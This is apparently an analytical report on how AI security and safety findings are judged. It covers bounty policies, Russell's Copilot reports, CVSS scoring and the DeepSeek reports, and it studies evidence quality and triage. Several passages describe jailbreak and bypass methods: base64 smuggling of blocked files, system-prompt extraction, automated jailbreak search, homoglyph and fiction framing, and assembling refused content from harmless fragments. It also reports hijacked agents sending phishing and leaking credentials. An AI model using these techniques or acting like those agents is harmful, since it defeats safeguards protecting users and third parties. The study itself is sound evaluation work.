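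Vendors were most likely to accept flaws that their policies described by result, such as access to another customer's data, and less likely to accept those described by technique, such as jailbreaking. A tester who used a jailbreak to obtain another customer's order should mention the order in the report's title, because a reviewer may reject a "jailbreak" before reading what it disclosed.

Bounty programmes don't generally pay less for AI flaws than for conventional ones. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same price scale for both, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

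The study covers policies up to August 2025, and some have since changed. It lists OpenAI among the companies that accept AI reports only through a separate, unpaid channel. OpenAI has since opened its safety bounty, although it still excludes jailbreaks.

### John Russell's four Copilot reports

In January 2026, the cybersecurity engineer John Russell published an account of four issues in Copilot that Microsoft had declined to call vulnerabilities. TecnetOne, a security company, describes them in three groups, which make four if the two forms of injection count separately:

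- Direct and indirect prompt injection exposed the system prompt. In the indirect form, the instructions come from material that Copilot reads.
- Russell got around the limits on file types by encoding a forbidden file in base64, which represents any file as ordinary text. Copilot accepted the text, and the file could then be rebuilt inside the session.
- He ran commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

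According to HackingPassion, Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". TecnetOne reports that Microsoft decided this because the effects stayed within the user's own session and nobody gained unauthorized data or higher privileges.

Russell's best argument is that Anthropic's Claude refused the same methods, so Microsoft can't simply attribute Copilot's behaviour to an unavoidable limitation of language models. The comparison is good evidence that Microsoft could tighten its controls, but it doesn't show that anyone was harmed. The refusals may also reflect a difference in features, since an assistant that gives users a place to run code has no general reason to refuse their commands.

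Microsoft's best argument is that it applied published rules. The Copilot bounty excludes system prompt leaks, injections that affect only the attacker, and cases where the model merely simulates running code. The programme's revision history shows that the exclusions last changed in September 2025, so Microsoft doesn't appear to have rewritten them in response to Russell.

OWASP supports Microsoft's conclusion about the system prompt, writing that "disclosure of the system prompt itself does not present the real risk" and that attackers can work out many of a product's rules just by using it. The risk depends on what the prompt contains or has to enforce. In one of OWASP's examples, a leaked prompt reveals a bank's limit of $5,000 in transactions a day. Knowing the limit helps a thief get around it if the bank relies on the chatbot to enforce it, but not if the payment system enforces it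 independently.

Microsoft's rule makes no exception for a prompt that contains a secret such as a database password. Google's 2023 criteria are better here because they accept a prompt extraction when the prompt contains sensitive information. Microsoft could still treat the password as an ordinary information disclosure, but a tester wouldn't learn this from its AI classification. TecnetOne doesn't report any secret in the prompt that Russell obtained.

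TecnetOne's account of the sandbox finding doesn't show that the commands really ran or that they reached anything outside the sandbox. Microsoft has fixed a sandbox flaw before. Windows Report's *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched* (2025) describes system-level command execution that the Dutch company Eye Security found in the business version of Copilot.

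The file-upload bypass is harder to judge because its importance depends on why the restriction exists. If Microsoft blocks certain files only because Copilot doesn't support them, getting one through is harmless. If a company relies on the restriction to stop employees from giving Copilot certain material, the bypass defeats the company's policy even though no outsider sees anything. Russell or Microsoft could settle this by identifying what the filter is supposed to protect and testing whether the rebuilt file can harm it.

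Indirect injection also deserves more attention than a leaked system prompt would suggest, because someone other than the Copilot user may have written the instructions. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, August 2026) describes how a malicious document let an attacker escape the sandbox and read a victim's Microsoft 365 data. This suggests that a vendor should investigate what else an indirect injection can do before closing the report, though it doesn't show that Russell's findings could have led to the same result.

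On the published evidence, Microsoft was right not to classify Russell's findings as disclosures of protected data. It applied the distinction consistently that month when it fixed Reprompt, an attack that could take a victim's data after one click (The Hacker News: *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot*, 2026). But a behaviour that falls outside the definition of a vulnerability can still be worth fixing, especially if a competitor has prevented it.

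### Scoring a disclosure and a bypass

Security teams commonly rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much the flaw damages confidentiality (whether the wrong people can read data), integrity (whether they can change it) and availability (whether the system keeps working).

*Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) gives an example of each kind of finding. In its example of a data disclosure, an injection makes a shop's chatbot look up another customer's order. In its example of a safety-filter bypass, a chatbot writes hateful text on request.

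Suppose both chatbots are public, need no login and have no special obstacles to an attack, and that no victim has to do anything. The exploitability part is then the same for both:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The four factors after 8.22 stand for access over the internet, low complexity, no account and no action by a victim. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, the impact part is

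6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. The score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place, except that a flaw with no impact scores 0 however easy it is to exploit.

| Finding | Confidentiality loss | Impact part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot reveals other customers' orders | High | 3.60 | 7.5 |
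| The chatbot writes hateful text | None | 0 | 0.0 |
| The chatbot gives working help with a nerve agent | None | 0 | 0.0 |

The 7.5 is a reasonable score for the disclosure. Both bypasses score zero, which is accurate by the system's definitions because neither reveals or changes anyone's data or stops the service. However, identical scores don't help decide which bypass to fix first.

A reviewer could argue that a bypass slightly damages integrity, since the model no longer follows its rules. Both bypasses would then score 5.3 instead of zero, the same as a leak with a low loss of confidentiality. Hateful text and nerve-agent instructions would still get the same score, however. Version 4.0 has a separate safety metric, but Barlow points out that it covers physical injury from exploiting a technical flaw, not harmful model behaviour in general.

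CVSS also has no metric for an attack's success rate. Attack complexity can only be low or high, and changing it to high would lower the order leak's score from 7.5 to 5.9. An injection that works 60% of the time and one that works 2% of the time could easily get the same score.

Severity labels can conflict even for disclosures. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch's score of 8.8 as high, which is correct on the CVSS scale, where "critical" starts at 9.0. Microsoft calls the flaw critical in its advisory, but its AI classification would suggest a third label, "important", because the victim has to click a link.

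SearchLeak, the later attack on the company version of Copilot, also needed a click, and Microsoft rated it critical too, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Microsoft calls its table a guideline and says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. Its ratings may therefore differ from the table, so it helps to check which scale produced each rating before comparing them.

### One number for each flaw

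The CVE catalogue gives a flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same problem. This works fairly well for EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, because Microsoft owned the affected product in each case and could say when it had fixed the flaw. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers, so the entries are useful mainly as a public record. With conventional software, customers can also use an entry to see which version to replace.

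Jailbreaks are harder to catalogue. The same wording may work on many companies' models at different rates, and may stop working after an unannounced update. It is also unclear whether a reworded request is a new flaw or another example of the old one. Giving every wording its own number would fill the catalogue with near-duplicates, but if one number covered every way of getting a model to ignore its rules, no developer could ever mark it as fixed.

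The clinic's own assistant leaked data because it lacked a permission check. This was a serious flaw, but no other clinic ran that assistant, so a catalogue entry would have helped nobody else.

### Proposed replacements

Barlow recommends keeping CVSS for security flaws and using a separate table for harmful output. Each company would define its own worst cases, then rate a finding by the type of harm, the audience and how widely people would see it. Hateful text in marketing for a children's book would rank above the same text on an internal page. Barlow also argues for basing rewards on the harmful result and its repeatability, not the cleverness of the bypass.

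This would fix the identical zeros, but scores from different companies would no longer be comparable. A company might also worry more about its reputation than about people who never use its product, so a table should at least include harm to those people. Otherwise, a bank could rate an embarrassing joke as more severe than help with a weapon. Barlow's employer, the bounty platform Intigriti, sells help with designing these tables, so it has an interest in the idea.

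Others want a new common score, such as OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, which adapts conventional scoring to AI systems, particularly language models and cloud services. Anyone designing a single scale for both kinds of finding would have to decide how many stolen customer records are as bad as one set of working weapons instructions. Two separate ratings would avoid that comparison and show readers which kind of harm the tester found.

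The *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, combines five weighted metrics, including the sensitivity of the affected systems and data (25% of the score), how easily the problem spreads (20%) and exploitability (15%). Exploitability ranges from theoretical weaknesses to attacks already in use, and the index as a whole gives more weight to observed evidence than to hypothetical worst cases. This is sensible for ranking past incidents but less suitable for deciding what to repair first, because a flaw like EchoLeak, which has no known victims, would score lower just because researchers found it before criminals did.

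## What do unvalidated reports do to assessments of AI risk?

Journalists, governments and customers judge AI risk from many findings at once, often without knowing which have been validated. In early 2025, security companies published three very different reports about DeepSeek. One described a real data disclosure, another a jailbreak test, and the third a supposed leak that the model may well have hallucinated. Readers could easily mistake all three for the same problem.

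### Three reports about DeepSeek

Wiz, a cloud security company, found the real disclosure. Its researchers listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses and noticed two unusual open ports (numbered entry points for network traffic). The ports led to a database that anybody could query from a browser without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats in plain text. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database.

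The researchers did not need to talk to the chatbot, let alone jailbreak it. They showed that the data was on DeepSeek's own servers and that nothing kept strangers out, but not that anyone else had copied it. They also warned that an attacker might be able to read passwords and files on the server, depending on its configuration, but they ran no queries to check.

Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of 400, and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. The program succeeded on all 50, and the test cost less than $50. On the same test, attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and 36% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*.

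R1 evidently resisted very little. The Wilson interval for 50 of 50 runs from 93% to 100%. But Cisco counted the requests for which its program found a jailbreak, which is different from the chance that a single attempt works. It counted an "affirmative answer" as a success and didn't report whether the answers were correct. It also set the model's temperature to 0. DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid repetitive or incoherent answers, and used 0.6 in its own app. The test doesn't show whether the app would have done better or worse.

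Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Cisco's comparison of models gives that idea little support. Futurism reported that attacks on Meta's Llama 3.1, which Cisco did not class as a reasoning model, succeeded 96% of the time, so Llama blocked only two more requests than R1. The o1 model does reason step by step, and it blocked 37. DeepSeek may instead have put less work into teaching R1 to refuse.

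The third report came from Wallarm, which sells API security. It jailbroke DeepSeek and published what it called the full system prompt and an answer in which the chatbot linked its own training to OpenAI's models. Wallarm offered no independent record to support either claim.

The published prompt is several paragraphs about being accurate, polite and concise. It contains no product name, date or tool, the details that would be hard to guess. Its first sentence is almost identical to the opening of the default system prompt Meta published for Llama 2 in 2023, so the model could easily have learned it from the web.

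DeepSeek's documentation also counts against Wallarm. In its instructions for developers using R1, DeepSeek says its official website and app use no system prompt, only templates for file uploads and web searches. For the May 2025 version, it published a system prompt, reproduced by NVIDIA, of two short lines giving the assistant's name, its maker and the date. Neither the templates nor this prompt resembles Wallarm's text. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Wallarm doesn't name the model it tested and may not have used R1, which DeepSeek's site offered only to users who switched on a "DeepThink" button. Wallarm says DeepSeek fixed the jailbreak, but DeepSeek could have done that even if the leaked text wasn't real.

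DeepSeek later told CERT/CC that its supposed system prompt was a hallucination. The same documentation makes this reply more believable, because R1 could not have leaked a system prompt if it had none.

The claim about OpenAI is no better supported. Chatbots often name the wrong developer. Zheng and colleagues found that 11 of the 41 models they tested did so. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained the base model behind R1 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. Ordinary web pages contain a lot of text by and about ChatGPT, which could explain the chatbot's answer. DeepSeek's statement doesn't clear the company either, since it covers only the base model and DeepSeek could have used OpenAI's output in later stages of training. An investigator would need DeepSeek's training records or OpenAI's account logs to settle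 the question, and jailbreaking a chatbot can't provide either.

Wallarm then asked GPT-4o to compare the published prompt with GPT-4o's own. GPT-4o described DeepSeek's prompt as emphasising neutrality "to the point of censorship", although the prompt only instructs the model to give neutral and balanced answers on controversial subjects. Wallarm admits the comparison is subjective, but the comparison still uses a text that may be invented as evidence about Chinese censorship.

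### How the findings merged

Fortune (2025) reported three kinds of finding in one story on 29 January. The security company Kela had got DeepSeek to give bomb-making instructions and to fabricate personal information about people, and Wiz had found the open database. Fortune described each finding accurately, but a hurried reader could conclude that the chatbot had been giving out the personal data in the database.

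Other accounts misstated the facts. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* was about Cisco's test, but it added that "the model has already suffered a security breach". It was referring to the database, and the model hadn't been involved. Fortune wrote on 2 February that Cisco had used 50 common jailbreak prompts, but those 50 prompts were the harmful requests, and Cisco's program created the jailbreaks. Futurism wrote in its headline that DeepSeek failed "every security test", although Cisco had run one kind of test and only Wiz's finding was about the security of users' data.

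Trend Micro's *What Is DeepSeek AI?* (2025) described more than a million log lines as the data of "over one million users". One conversation can produce dozens of log lines. If each user had generated 100 lines, a million lines would represent 10,000 people. Trend Micro also reported two exposed databases, whereas Wiz described one database at two addresses.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that lists Wiz's finding as *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025). The monitor reasonably includes it because an AI system's data was exposed and users' privacy suffered. But anyone who used the monitor to estimate how often language models leak data would wrongly count this incident, in which the data was exposed by a database without a password rather than by the model.

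### CAISI's evaluation

CAISI kept these questions apart better when it tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. The results are in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, which reports jailbreaks and agent hijacking separately:

| Test | DeepSeek's most secure model (R1-0528) | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered when a common jailbreak was used | 94% | 8% |
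| Likelihood that an agent follows malicious instructions | 12 times that of the US models | – |

Hijacking is closer to a data disclosure than jailbreaking is. When CAISI tested hijacked agents in a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. This shows that an agent built on R1-0528 could give away real credentials if it had access to them, but not that anyone has lost credentials this way.

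The release gives the hijacking result only as a ratio. A rate twelve times as high could mean 12% compared with 1%, or 96% compared with 8%, and a company deciding whether to deploy such an agent would want to know which is closer.

CAISI ran the models from their downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Its results therefore don't measure the security of DeepSeek's servers, where Wiz found the open database. A determined attacker can also avoid the safeguards that CAISI tested. In a later assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, published by NIST, CAISI pointed out that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards no matter how well it resists jailbreaks.

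The politics of the release are a reason for some caution. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, says in it that the results show "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's "US models" were four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cisco had found an older American model, Llama 3.1, nearly as easy to jailbreak as R1, so nationality isn't a reliable guide to how easily a model can be jailbroken. The gap between 94% and 8% is still good evidence about the models CAISI tested, and it agrees with Cisco's result.

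Those models are now out of date, so a buyer can't use the 2025 figures to judge DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers the newer model's capabilities and cost but has no jailbreak or hijacking figures.

### From a success rate to a risk

Cisco's 100% is easy to misread as the probability that R1 will cause harm. For a person who asks a model for help with a crime, a simple version of that probability is

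chance of harm = P(bypass works) × P(answer is good enough to use) × P(person carries out the rest)

Cisco measured only the first factor, the success rate. If one in five of R1's answers is good enough to use and one person in 50 would go on to attack someone, the chance of harm is 1 × 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4%. For a more capable model with o1's success rate of 26% and four in five answers good enough to use, the chance is 0.26 × 0.8 × 0.02, or about 0.42%. The second model would be slightly more dangerous, even though it refused most of the requests and R1 refused none. The inputs other than the success rates are hypothetical, but the example shows why success rates can't rank models by danger without some measure of answer quality.

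A misread report can also lead companies to spend money on the wrong protections. Cisco concluded that companies need third-party guardrails, which it sells. Wallarm offered a free jailbreak test. Wiz, which sells cloud security, concluded that the more immediate dangers lie in basic infrastructure such as exposed databases. Each company may be right about its own finding, but each looked for the kind of problem it is paid to solve.

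No guardrail would have protected DeepSeek's users from the open database, because Wiz's queries never passed through the model. A company that ran R1 on its own servers would have kept its chats out of DeepSeek's database, but it would still have had a model that Cisco could jailbreak for under $50. An open database needs an access control, while a model that can be jailbroken may need a filter, and a buyer who has read only that DeepSeek is "insecure" can't tell which to pay for.

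### Triage when most reports are false

Even a good reviewer will accept many false reports if real ones are rare. Suppose a vendor receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are real, and its reviewer judges both real and false reports correctly 90% of the time. The reviewer would accept about 45 real reports and 95 false ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 45 | 5 | 50 |
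| False | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 reports the reviewer accepts, only 45, or 32%, are real. If someone published the number of accepted reports as the number of breaches, the total would be almost three times the true number. The main cause is the small share of submitted reports that are real, rather than the reviewer's skill. If 500 of the 1,000 reports were real, the same reviewer would accept 450 real ones and 50 false ones, so 90% of the accepted reports would be real.

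A second reviewer with the same accuracy helps if the two make independent mistakes. About 40 real reports and ten false ones would pass both reviews, raising the share of accepted reports that are real to 81%. But a convincing invented customer list is likely to fool both reviewers for the same reason. Asking for a canary or a negative control works better because it gives the reviewer new evidence. If that cut the reviewer's error rate on false reports from 10% to 1%, about ten false reports would pass, along with all 45 real ones.

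False reports take a lot of time to check. In HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026), security leaders put the average time to validate a critical finding at 30 hours. If the 95 false reports were all submitted as critical, validating them would take 2,850 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. This is an upper estimate, since most reports aren't critical and the 30 hours may include waiting.

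The assumption that 5% of reports are real is plausible. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data, wrote in July 2025 that about 5% of that year's security reports had turned out to be genuine. He complained that volunteers were losing time to believable reports written with AI, and the project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Those reports were about ordinary software, so reviewers could at least run the code to check them, whereas a reviewer who receives a chatbot's supposed secrets may have nothing to run.

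A report made with AI assistance can still be correct. Wordfence, which protects WordPress websites, welcomes such research and pays for it. Its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share of submissions researchers said they had made with some help from AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by the spring. Problems arise when AI reduces the work of writing a report but not the work of checking it. VulnCheck (2026), which tracks attacks on software, counted more than 14,400 exploits written for flaws catalogued in 2025, a rise of 16.5% in a year. It associated much of the growth with AI-generated code, some of which didn't work or was misleading.

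### What HackerOne's growth figures show

Counts of reports that somebody has accepted are more useful than counts of everything submitted. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many companies, publishes some of the most quoted ones. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* covers July 2024 to June 2025 and counts valid reports about AI, and HackerOne (2025) gave the growth in prompt injection in its press release. The number of programmes that covered AI or received a valid AI report also rose steeply, to 1,121. Dividing by that growth gives a rough figure per programme:

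| Measure | Growth in a year | New total as a multiple of the old | Change per programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes with AI | 270% | 3.7 | – |
| Valid AI reports | 210% | 3.1 | down 16% |
| Prompt injection reports | 540% | 6.4 | up 73% |
| Rewards for valid AI reports | 339% | 4.4 | up 19% |

The average programme therefore had fewer valid AI reports than a year earlier. The total still tripled, because many more companies invited such reports. HackerOne counts a programme partly by whether it received a valid AI report, which weakens this calculation.

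Reports of prompt injection grew faster than the number of programmes. Systems may have become easier to attack, companies may have connected more of them to outside data, or more researchers may have been looking. The growth rate doesn't show which of these caused the increase. It also doesn't show the scale without the starting number, because increases from five reports to 32 and from 500 to 3,200 are both 540%.

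Reports of prompt injection are also not attacks, although they were soon described that way. HackerOne's press release refers to "prompt injection vulnerabilities", but HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* calls them "attacks", as does *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks* (Knowles, 2025). A reader could reasonably conclude that criminals were attacking chatbots six times as often. HackerOne adds that the reports include injections that "may reveal" personal information, but an estimate of breaches would need the number that did reveal it.

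Of the valid AI reports, 35% concerned safety, such as unethical uses or unreliable output, and 65% concerned security. The fastest growth highlighted in HackerOne's 2026 report was in system prompt leakage, up 557% in two years, and misinformation, up 455%. A leaked system prompt may contain nothing sensitive, and misinformation is by definition false. Reports of either can be valid, but counting them as "AI breaches" would be a mistake.

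The 2026 report puts growth in all valid AI reports at 222% over two years. If this figure uses the same starting year and definition as the earlier 210%, almost all the growth came in the first year, and the second added only about 4% (3.22 ÷ 3.10). HackerOne may have changed its method, so this is not firm evidence that the rise has stopped. But projecting 210% growth for a second year would have given almost ten times the starting number of reports, and HackerOne counted just over three times that number.

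Counting the same findings in different ways adds to these problems. CERT/CC's note about jailbreaks in early 2025 describes two techniques, one of which worked on eight services and the other on seven. One person could count this as one report, another as two flaws, and a third as 15 pairings of a technique with a service. Each count would be defensible, as long as nobody compared it with a total of a different kind.

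### Discovery and exploitation

Attackers may never use a flaw, even one that has been validated. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with the help of AI and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. The flaws were mostly in ordinary software such as Windows and Linux, so the figure doesn't measure how often attackers exploit chatbots. It does show that the number of flaws discovered can far exceed the number attackers use.

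The gap was widest for Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which used Claude to look for flaws. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace 126 of them to published entries in the CVE catalogue and one to a known attack. He concludes that the danger of AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped so far.

That conclusion is fair for the first half of 2026, but the low rate has other possible causes. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it is published, so recent discoveries have had little time to appear in the count of attacks. Owners may also have repaired some flaws before anyone could use them. The count of 23,019 findings overstates the harm, but there might have been more than one attack if criminals had found the flaws first.

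### The Claude Fable 5 claims

A researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed in June 2026 to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model. @IT's *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026) describes the claim based on an article in GBHackers on Security. By this account, the researcher used several cooperating agents and combined many methods, including replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets and presenting harmful questions as fiction or academic review.

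In the most interesting method, the researcher says he asked only for harmless-looking pieces, such as general principles and single steps, and assembled them outside the chat into something the model would have refused to write. If each answer was acceptable by itself, it is debatable whether the safety filter failed. The method could still be dangerous, because the assembled result could harm a victim.

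@IT mentions no independent attempt to repeat the bypass and no expert who tested whether the assembled instructions worked. A sceptic could object that anyone who knows which pieces to request, and how to put them together, may already know most of the answer. @IT notes that there was no evidence of Fable 5 being used in a real attack, and that Anthropic had not yet given a detailed response. AISI had bypassed every system it had tested by December 2025, which makes the claim plausible but does not validate it.

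The account also doesn't mention a suspension of the model, so it isn't evidence that the bypass led to one. Events a few days apart can easily look like cause and effect. A statement from Anthropic explaining why it withdrew the model, or a record showing that it was investigating Pliny's method at the time, would be much better evidence.

### Dismissing real findings

Too much scepticism can be as harmful as too little. In the triage example, a reviewer who rejected all 1,000 reports unread would be right more often (95%) than the reviewer who assessed them (90%), but would miss every real flaw. Similarly, a vendor that dismisses every supposed leak as a hallucination can be right in most cases and still leave its customers exposed.

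A better comparison includes the cost of each mistake. If the 95 false reports take 30 hours each, at $100 an hour, they cost $285,000, or about $6,300 for each of the 45 real flaws that the reviewer accepts. That is expensive for catching a leaked greeting message but very cheap for catching a leaked database of medical records, so a vendor should accept more false alarms when the system under test has access to sensitive data.

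The less likely a vendor is to deny a real leak, the more an outsider should believe its denial. If a report has a 50% chance of being genuine and the vendor denies every report, its denial leaves the chance at 50%. If the vendor instead checks its records, denies every false report and wrongly denies only one real leak in ten, its denial lowers the chance to about 9% (0.1 ÷ 1.1). Outsiders can rarely catch a false denial, because the vendor usually holds the only record that would expose it. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could reduce this problem by confidentially comparing the leaked text with the vendor's original.

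An honest reviewer can make the same mistake. The clinic's booking assistant named three real patients and two invented ones. A reviewer who looked up one name at random would have had a 40% chance of picking an invented one, and might then have closed the case as a hallucination, even though one invented name doesn't show that the others were invented.

#### Rules that discourage reports

Rules meant to filter out bad reports also exclude some good ones. OpenAI's requirement that a hijack work at least half the time can exclude an attack that would succeed on thousands of people. Most bounties also exclude jailbreaks. Testers had no official way to report anything to 96 of the 264 vendors that Piao and colleagues studied.

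Stopping payments, as curl did, involves the same trade-off. If this deters the senders of 800 of the 950 false reports and ten of the 50 real ones, the reviewer accepts 36 real reports and 15 false ones. The share of accepted reports that are real rises from 32% to 71%, but the vendor misses 14 real flaws instead of five. Volunteers with no time to spare may reasonably choose this, but a company that holds millions of people's conversations has much less excuse, because it can afford more reviewers.

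Vendors can also discourage reports by asking for too much proof. Wiz stopped after listing what DeepSeek's database contained, because going further would have meant reading people's private chats. A vendor that rejected such a report for lack of evidence would reward researchers who copy more data than they need.

#### Warnings that came true

Some findings looked harmless because they came from a laboratory. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues extracted personal details from GPT-2, which a sceptic could have dismissed because GPT-2 was a research model and its training data was already public on the web. Three years later, some of the same researchers extracted personal details from ChatGPT, a commercial product. In 2024, Bargury described how an attacker could combine a way into Copilot with a way to get data out. In January 2025, Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, which did both with one email.

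Other warnings came true because nobody acted on them. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Attackers with little skill got past the newer model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. DeepSeek could have found this weakness by testing its new model against the old jailbreak.

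These cases don't justify an emergency response to every warning, because people remember the warnings that came true and nobody keeps a list of the rest. Garrity's 1.3% figure suggests that attackers ignore most published flaws, at least at first.

Official lists of exploited flaws have gaps too, so a flaw's absence from one is weak evidence that it is harmless. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, runs deliberately vulnerable computers to see what attackers do to them. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws against these machines, and only 12 were on the list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Two of the missing flaws were in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Attackers had used them to break in and steal login credentials, probably including keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services.

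A vendor that can neither confirm nor rule out a report can keep it open, record what evidence is missing, and review the report again when someone supplies that evidence.
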